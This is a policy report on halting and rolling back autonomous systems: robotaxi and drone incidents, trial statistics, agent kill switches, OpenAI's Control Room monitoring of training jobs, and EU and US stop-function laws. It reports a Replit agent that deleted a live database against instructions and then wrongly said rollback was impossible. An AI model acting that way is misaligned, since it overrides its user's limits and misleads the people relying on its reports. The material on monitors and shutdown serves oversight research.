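The ability to stop a system is most clearly valuable when damage builds up over time. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that one attempted repair made the problem worse, because staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. They were trying to diagnose the fault while the losses grew, and an immediate halt would have required them to understand much less about it.

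A human veto works best when approval requests are rare and the person has information the system lacks. The Allegheny staff had their own information about the families, and the people supervising web agents paid attention when asked to confirm a purchase. A person who has to approve hundreds of routine actions will probably miss a dangerous one. If the software is also better at the task, the person may block more good decisions than bad ones.

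Undoing an action does not require quick reactions, so loss of attention and slow takeovers are poor arguments against it. None of these studies tests an undo function directly, so they offer little evidence about it. Green criticises laws that let people request a human review after an automated decision. Many of those affected do not know about the right or lack the means to use it, and a correction can arrive after the harm is done. An undo function is therefore more useful if the operator looks for errors without waiting for complaints and can find them while the effects are still reversible.

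## What has gone wrong, and how much can a limited trial prove?

Driverless cars and delivery drones have failed in public several times since 2023, usually while someone still had some power to intervene. Only two of the five cases below involved an exemption from a federal rule. Cruise and Waymo did not need the exemption that Zoox did, because their cars had steering wheels and pedals. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains this for Waymo.

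| Failure | Federal exemption? | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| A Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | No | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and NHTSA later fined the company |
| Two Amazon drones hit a crane, October 2025 | Yes, from the FAA | The FAA and NTSB investigated |
| Waymo cars stall in a power cut, December 2025 | No | A state commission questioned Waymo |
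| A Zoox car drives into a fire scene, June 2026 | Yes, from NHTSA | NHTSA discussed the cause with Zoox, which recalled its software |
| Waymo cars enter a freeway construction closure, November 2026 | No | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

NHTSA's exemptions cover a car's equipment, so whether a car has one is a poor guide to how well it drives.

### Cruise's crash and its incomplete report

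On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The driverless car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. That is usually sensible after a minor collision, but here the safest action was to stay still. The movement lasted only seconds, so a remote assistant probably could not have understood the scene in time to stop it. A human driver might have made the same mistake, but most would have got out to look before moving the car.

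Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this crash and Uber's in Tempe as crashes that shut down driverless programmes.

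The state's suspension, 22 days after the crash, was a human override of the whole fleet. An incomplete report can delay this kind of override, the only one a company does not control, because regulators can't act on a danger they don't know about.

### When too many cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

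Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to assistants rose well above normal and answers took longer, so some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo was counting stops rather than cars, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, although several accounts describe 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

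The cars still hindered the emergency response. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) reports that the cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

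KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at the same moment. But a small rise in demand can make the service much worse if requests start arriving faster than operators can answer them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the operators can handle 70 requests a minute. Cars rarely wait long at 65 requests a minute, but if demand rises 15 percent, to 75, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about four minutes.

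In this case the human veto was part of the problem. The cars stopped because their software could not continue without an answer, and a car that stops in an intersection can be as dangerous as one that crosses without permission. Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure (Fortune, 2025). Waymo could have suspended the service sooner, and it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

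Waymo also responded to the overload by changing its software, which can now mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there send fewer requests for human confirmation. This is probably a better solution than hiring enough people to handle a rare surge in requests, but it leaves more decisions to the software. Waymo therefore relies less on human confirmation, which matters to anyone who counts it as a safeguard.

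In two cases, first responders switched off a Waymo car's automated driving and moved the car using its manual controls. They could not have moved a Zoox car this way, because it has no manual controls.

The commission raised the outage in a rulemaking that was already under way. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first claimed its stoppage figures were confidential. Waymo released them three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Since July 1, 2026, a state law passed before the outage has required companies to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

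Three days later, heavy Fourth of July traffic trapped Waymo cars in San Francisco until their batteries died, and tow trucks removed several. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026), Representative Kevin Mullin then proposed a federal bill on hotlines and training for first responders. Senator Edward Markey had already asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. Markey (2026) found that companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistants varied widely.

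### Two drones and one crane

A human had more time to intervene before two Amazon delivery drones hit a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025. Workers had put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning. The first drone hit it at about 9:49 (NTSB, *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA*, 2025), and the second at about 9:58 (NTSB, *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*, 2025). A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

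The drones were flying under an FAA exemption, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was still examining the damage when the second drone arrived nine minutes later. That is long enough to recall or reroute a drone if the person in charge knows about the danger, but the crane operator presumably had no quick way to reach Amazon's pilots.

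The second collision shows why a company should treat the loss of one drone as a warning about the others. An automatic rule that held every flight on a route after an unexplained crash might have saved the second drone, even if nobody knew about the crane.

Amazon paused its deliveries in the area, then resumed them on October 3 after an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The federal investigations had barely begun. Amazon therefore decided for itself when it was safe to restart, whereas Cruise had needed California's permission.

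### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox car drove through heavy smoke into an active fire scene that crews had not marked with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. A remote worker then guided it into reverse, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The remaining human control helped only after the car had entered the scene.

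Zoox told NHTSA about the event on June 25 because its demonstration exemption required a report. Nobody had been hurt, and the recall report mentions no collision, so NHTSA's standing order on crashes would probably not have covered it. The exemption therefore gave the agency a warning it might not have received about an ordinary robotaxi.

Two weeks later, Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, wrote to every developer of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that such scenes were not rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency. He told developers to focus on the problem immediately and expect meetings by the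 end of the month. The letter did not name any company or impose new operating limits.

Zoox filed a recall on July 16 for all 105 cars with the software, and estimated that all of them had the defect. The company had installed new software the day before, which it could do quickly because it owned and controlled the whole fleet. But the fix still came 25 days after the fire, and Zoox added interim precautions only after its safety committee decided on a recall on July 7. The company's commercial exemption took effect just over two weeks after it filed the recall.

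### California's freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits after finding that its driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

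The DMV acted within six days and restricted Waymo only on the roads where the problem had occurred, so the company could keep serving city streets. The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second halt to freeway rides that year.

California could restrict a driverless service even where no federal exemption applied, because it requires a permit to run one. NHTSA's Operational Authorizations for Zoox could serve the same purpose nationally. Without a permit or authorization requirement, a regulator may have to establish a defect before it can restrict a service.

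### How safe have Waymo's cars been?

These failures have to be set against a very large number of uneventful trips. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
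|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. The difference is large even allowing for chance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes the data other researchers need to check its calculations.

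Waymo raised its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers because people never report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. This correction is reasonable but uncertain. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower.

The comparison excludes freeways, so it is not evidence about the service that California restricted. It also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, even if the patient dies. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes sense for estimating the effect on current road safety, but a comparison with careful drivers would be a harder test.

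The best independent evidence is from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often do not report serious crashes, so three researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of them had to agree.

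The analysis started with 977 separate incidents from all companies. Removing those that were not crashes, were not on public roads or did not involve automated driving, along with two that had incomplete descriptions, left 736. Only 159 of these seemed serious enough to report, and 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. That gave Waymo a crash rate 68 percent below the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis.

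Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3 percent higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. Part of the difficulty in San Francisco is choosing which human drivers to compare with. The IIHS researchers used a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo adjusted its benchmark to match the parts of the city where its cars drive. The human injury-crash rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS benchmark and 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo's cars do better than both, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark.

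Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. The study also relies on subjective judgments about short and sometimes redacted descriptions. Still, two methods point to fewer injury crashes, and reporting practices are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Neither result can be assumed to hold for Zoox, Tesla or Cruise. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes that people might have reported involving Cruise cars with no driver inside, but they could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published enough mileage data. A strong record for Waymo shows that a driverless service can have few crashes, but it doesn't show whether another company's service does.

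### The rule of three

Rare failures are hard to rule out with a small trial, even a perfect one. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how hard. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on each attempt, and each attempt is independent. The chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on *p*, set that chance to 5 percent:

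(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

In Utah's acne pilot, doctors check the prescriptions of 100 patients in the first stage and 500 in the second. If they found no dangerous prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If they found none among the 500, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. At that rate, software that wrote 10,000 prescriptions would make 60 dangerous mistakes. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial alone would not establish that.

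A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. With one dangerous prescription among 500, the bound would be about 0.95 percent.

The calculation matters more for Doctronic, whose software renews a much wider range of drugs. If doctors checked a particular drug only five times and found no mistakes, the upper bound for that drug would be 45 percent, using the exact formula because 3/*n* works only when *p* is small. A good average across 192 medicines could therefore hide a serious problem with one of them.

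### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

If human drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to recent US averages, robotaxis would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse. After *n* miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is about 3/*n*, which equals 1.2 per 100 million miles when *n* is 250 million.

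More common crashes take much less driving to assess. The next table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries and assumes that each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 105 cars, the number in Zoox's recall, would cover 5.25 million miles a year. The 5,000 cars that Zoox may build under its commercial exemption would cover 250 million.

| Outcome to rule out at the human rate | Failure-free miles needed | 105 cars | 5,000 cars |
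|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury crash | 0.8 million | 8 weeks | About a day |
| A crash with a serious injury or death | 14 million | 2.7 years | 3 weeks |
| A death | 250 million | 48 years | 1 year |

So a small fleet can provide useful evidence about ordinary injury crashes but almost none about deaths. At this mileage, the one-year demonstration exemption would have supplied about 2 percent of the miles needed. If Zoox then built cars at a steady pace up to its limit, the fleet would reach 250 million miles at about the time the commercial exemption ended, too late for NHTSA to use the evidence in deciding whether to allow the deployment.

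People could also die while this evidence is being collected. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, about three people would die, on average, during those 250 million miles. That is a good reason to expand the trial in stages and watch for less serious failures first. It is not a reason to ban the trial, because human drivers would have killed the same number over that distance.

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles in San Francisco, killing one person. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. One death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. Waymo says it has not driven far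 enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

A regulator can use simulations as well as miles driven. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can cover dangerous situations that a real fleet rarely encounters. However, they test only the situations that somebody thought to include, and few people would have included a blackout affecting 829 cars.

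Serious injury crashes can also provide an early estimate of the risk of deaths, if software that causes fewer serious crashes also causes fewer fatal ones. That seems likely, but it could be false if the software has an unusual weakness. For example, a car might be excellent at avoiding other cars but fail to recognise that someone is trapped underneath it.

### Software changes during the trial

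The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same, but robotaxi companies keep changing their software. Zoox installed new software across its fleet in December 2025 after cars crossed lane lines unnecessarily, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). It introduced the software with the smoke defect on April 23, 2026, and replaced it on July 15. All three changes happened during the one-year demonstration.

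At the assumed mileage, 105 cars would have driven about 1.2 million miles in those 83 days. That is less than half a percent of the 250 million miles needed to rule out a human-level death rate for that version alone.

Safety evidence gathered before a software update can still be useful, because most of the system may be unchanged, but the update can introduce a defect. Waymo combines the miles driven by different software versions and notes that recent miles make up a larger share of the total because its fleet is growing. It uses separate tests to decide whether each new version is ready. A regulator who wants to rely on an older safety record should therefore ask what has changed since then and how the company tested those changes.

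The same problem arises when unchanged software is given a different task. Waymo's long record on city streets did not include construction closures on freeways. Zoox's limits on routes, speeds and weather make its trial safer, but a good result applies mainly within those limits.

### Failures that affect the whole fleet

The rule also assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. This mostly holds for human drivers, because one person's lapse of attention does not spread to thousands of others. It may not hold for cars running the same software, which can all make the same mistake on the same day.

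During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals. Those crossings are good evidence about how a car handles a dark signal, but they are only one test of how the fleet handles a citywide blackout. A larger fleet would have produced more crossings, but they would still have come from one blackout, and the extra cars might have overloaded the assistants sooner.

For fleet-wide failures, counting days makes more sense than counting miles. After 365 days without one, the upper bound on their rate is 3/365, or about 0.8 percent a day, which still allows for three such failures a year. A company that ran 5,000 cars instead of 105 would learn nothing more about this rate, and each failure would be much worse.

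Some of these failures are easier to find by deliberately causing them. A regulator could require a company to simulate a flood of requests for help, cut the data connection to part of its fleet, or show how quickly it can stop every car. These tests would provide more useful evidence about a blackout than another month without incidents, though they would not reveal every shared weakness.

### Failures that nobody reports

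A trial can look perfect because nobody recorded its failures. If a company learns of only a share *r* of them, a clean record becomes more likely, and the upper bound rises to about 3/(*nr*). Suppose the acne software writes 500 prescriptions and none is reported as dangerous, but doctors and patients would report only a quarter of the dangerous ones. The upper bound would be 2.4 percent, not 0.6 percent. Reviewing every prescription should catch more errors than waiting for complaints, though a reviewer can still miss some.

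Robotaxi companies probably report injury crashes more completely than human drivers do, because their vehicles' sensors detect collisions and the companies risk federal penalties if they fail to report them. This can make robotaxis look worse in a simple comparison, so both Waymo and the IIHS researchers tried to adjust for it. But even a complete count of crashes can leave out important details, as Cruise's reports did, or omit other harms, such as blocked ambulances.

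The number of trials is often missing too. No federal rule requires every robotaxi company to publish its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month and location, separate driverless miles from supervised ones, and state in crash reports whether a remote worker was steering the vehicle or only advising it. Researchers could then calculate *n* for every company and see how much of the driving humans still did.

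## Can AI agents be stopped or their actions undone, and does any law require it?

A robotaxi comes to a standstill when it receives a stop command, but stopping an AI agent may not stop what it has started, because the agent works through other people's computers, which may carry on without it.

Most agents run in a loop. The model writes out an action, such as a search of a supplier's catalogue. Ordinary software around the model performs the action with a tool and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next action. Whoever runs the agent can break this loop in several places:

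| Interrupt | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model's output | New decisions | Commands already running and messages already in a queue |
| Block a tool | One kind of action, such as payments | Attempts to get the same result with another tool |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Access to the accounts they open | Sessions that stay valid until they expire |
| Shut down its computer | Everything on that machine | Work on other machines, including other agents it launched |

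Revoking credentials is useful when nobody knows exactly what the agent is doing, because it cuts off access to many services at once. Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, released a tool for this in April 2026. The trade outlet Forkast called the tool a functional kill switch for AI agents. The connected services have to cooperate, and a service that checks only whether a login has expired may keep accepting the agent for another hour.

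Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do damage. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases and someone halts it after it has deleted the old copies but before it has written the new ones, the records can be lost. Within a single database, engineers prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Transactions rarely span the systems of a supplier, a bank and an email provider, so an agent that deals with all three may need to finish a step before it can stop safely.

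### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this. It connects every research job that runs a model, including agents in training and evaluation.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how Control Room blocks a training job. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and blocks the request. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

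If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all connected jobs by default. OpenAI can apply this stricter rule than the published terms for Zoox's cars when they lost their connection because a paused research job doesn't block a road. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that some training jobs also stop without a human decision if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

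The 35 seconds start when a person or monitor decides to intervene, so noticing the problem takes additional time. Refusing the next request also does not by itself cancel a command the agent has already sent to another computer. Still, a halt this fast would be valuable in a failure that builds slowly. At the rate Knight Capital lost money in 2012, the firm would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds, a little over 1 percent of its actual loss.

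The 35-second figure covers research jobs only. OpenAI has separate shutdown arrangements for the models it offers to customers, so a business that uses one of those models in its own agent cannot count on the same shutdown time.

### How rollback works

The simplest rollback restores a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's earlier state. This can recover deleted files exactly, but it also erases whatever other people did after the copy was made. If a company takes a snapshot every hour, everyone loses half an hour of work on average in a restoration. The company can restore only the systems it controls.

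For everything else, engineers use compensating actions, such as refunding a payment. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method called a saga, which pairs each step of a long task with a compensating step. If the task fails partway through, the system runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, in reverse order. This works only if the compensating steps themselves succeed.

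Compensating for an action may not return a system to its original state. A customer who waits a week for a refund goes without the money for that time, and may miss a rent payment because of it.

Delaying an action is often easier than reversing it. Gmail, for example, can hold an outgoing email for up to 30 seconds in case the sender reconsiders. That is enough time for a person to catch a typing mistake, but the email could be sent before a halt as slow as OpenAI's took effect. A company that relies on delays has to make them longer than the time it needs to notice a problem and respond.

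### One purchasing agent, three kinds of action

Suppose a company asks an agent to buy 4 office chairs at $200 each, but the agent orders 40 and pays the supplier $8,000. It then emails a rival supplier to decline an offer and mistakenly attaches the first supplier's confidential price list.

| Step | Before it goes through | Afterwards | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Delete the draft | Ask the supplier to cancel, or return the chairs | Delivery costs and any restocking fee |
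| Card payment | Cancel the authorisation | Ask for a refund or dispute the charge | The use of the money in the meantime |
| Bank transfer | Cancel it if the bank has not sent it | Ask the recipient to send it back | The money, if the recipient refuses |
| Email | Delete it from the queue | Send a correction and ask the recipient to delete the file | The secrecy of the prices |

The order is the easiest step to fix, and the email is the hardest. Stopping the agent after the payment would have kept the price list secret, but the company would still have had too many chairs. A spending limit would not have stopped the email, because it cost nothing to send.

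Some obvious responses would make things worse. If the company revokes all the agent's credentials, the agent can no longer cancel the order, so an employee needs separate access to the supplier's account. If the company restores its purchasing database to that morning's snapshot, it erases its own record of an order that the supplier is still preparing to ship. An agent restarted from those records might buy the chairs again. The iLet pump could likewise deliver too much insulin because it has no record of doses injected by hand.

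The company could prevent most of this by having the agent prepare all three steps and asking a person to approve them together before anything is sent outside the company. People tire of constant approval requests, but one request for a purchase of this size is easy to justify.

### What deployed agents offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, based on public information and comments from developers, without testing the products. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way despite working autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which a manager with one faulty agent out of 200 might hesitate to do.

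Agents also differ in whether they ask for approval before acting. ChatGPT Agent asks the user before sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, does not, and users cannot easily steer it while it is running. For 12 of the 30 agents, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit, which makes it harder to know when to stop an agent.

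Some of these products may have undocumented controls, and some will have changed since 2025. The survey's fields on autonomy and control cover approvals, monitoring and emergency stops but not rollback, so Staufer and colleagues give no count of agents that can undo their own actions.

Research on Claude agents suggests that rollback may be needed less often than expected. According to besthub.dev's *AI Agents*, a second-hand summary, about 80 percent of tool calls had some safeguard, 73 percent kept some human involvement, and fewer than 1 percent were irreversible. But agents make many tool calls, and if each had a 0.5 percent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a task with 100 calls would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, so a coding agent might go weeks without making one,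 while an agent that answers customers' emails might make one every few minutes.

Reversible damage can look permanent to the person dealing with it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

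Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to follow, not an interrupt, because nothing blocked the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both measures limit what the agent can do, whatever the model writes. The incident is also a good reason to give people a restore function that works without the agent's help or advice.

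### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest legal requirement for a stop function. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must enable the people who oversee it to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

The word "reverse" in Article 14 comes close to requiring an undo function. For example, an official could reverse a system's refusal of a benefit by granting it. But the article does not require providers to make the consequences reversible, so it would not help someone whose home was repossessed in the meantime. It also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that a stop button would be useless or dangerous in a particular product, much as NHTSA argued about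 brake pedals within a passenger's reach.

Article 14 covers two groups of AI systems. The first is systems for listed sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. The second is systems that affect safety in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, when the product needs an outside assessment. Cars and aircraft fall under separate EU laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

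Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants normally counts as high-risk, while one that buys office chairs does not. A provider can also decide for itself that a system on the sensitive list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and document that decision. This exception resembles American self-certification, but it does not cover systems that profile people.

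The EU originally planned to apply these duties to the sensitive uses from August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved the date to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Forkast also gives December 2027 for workplace systems. A system on the market before its deadline generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies some reason to launch early.

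AI agents run on general-purpose models. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to an article on the website of Congressman Ted Lieu. Those powers could keep an unsafe model off the market, but they do not give an office worker a way to stop an individual agent.

Financial regulation has a more demanding stop rule. EU investment firms that trade by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. This does not reverse completed trades, so a separate rule requires exchanges to be able to cancel or correct transactions in exceptional cases. An AI agent that trades shares for such a firm would come under these rules whether or not the AI Act counts the agent as high-risk.

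### American stop duties

California came close to requiring a shutdown function in 2024. Under Senate Bill 1047, developers of the most expensive models could not have begun training until they had built in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown." This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that others had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

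A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law does not require a shutdown function, though a company could include one in its framework.

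Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards. Most of the Act limits the state's power to restrict private computing, so any future Montana requirement that operators be able to disable AI might have to comply with those limits.

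Congress was considering several proposals in early December 2026. Only one clearly centres on a stop function:

| Proposal | Duty to build a stop function | Government's power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" | Block a release or issue an emergency halting order |
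| MONITOR Act | None reported | Approve models before release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | None reported | Block dangerous models |

The last three rows follow Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*. A power to block a release applies to the whole model. Once the model is on the market, customers could run millions of agents on it without a stop button on any of them. The SAFE draft goes further because the Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately after it became law, but *The strongest AI bills yet* notes that most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start.

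The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a shutdown once it determined that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown command, at least 10 deaths, and economic damage of $100 million or more. A company could appeal, but its petition to DHS would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

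The bill also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, this definition might include an agent that buys the wrong chairs. DHS would be unlikely to order a shutdown over such an error, because its response would have to be proportionate, but companies might have to report a huge number of trivial events within 15 days.

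The bill is also narrow because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in that preceded the bill began in such a test, with an unreleased model. Nor would the bill treat a technical defect in a stop function as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it.

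The bill does not require companies to undo what a system has done. DHS would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the AI, but replacing a faulty agent does not reverse actions it has already taken, such as sending emails.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. It has some Republican support beyond its co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

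State rules requiring a way to stop AI agents may depend on what else Congress passes. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the November revision would keep state laws that give people stronger protection.

### Programmes that could waive a stop duty

An AI sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with relief from some rules. Utah's medical pilots are one example, and the EU, Texas and Senator Ted Cruz have adopted or proposed broader versions:

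| Programme | What the company gets | Time limit | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | Supervised testing and protection from some fines | Set for each project, and extendable | The authority writes a final report |
| EU real-world test | Permission to test a high-risk system before sale | Six months, plus up to six more | Serious incidents |
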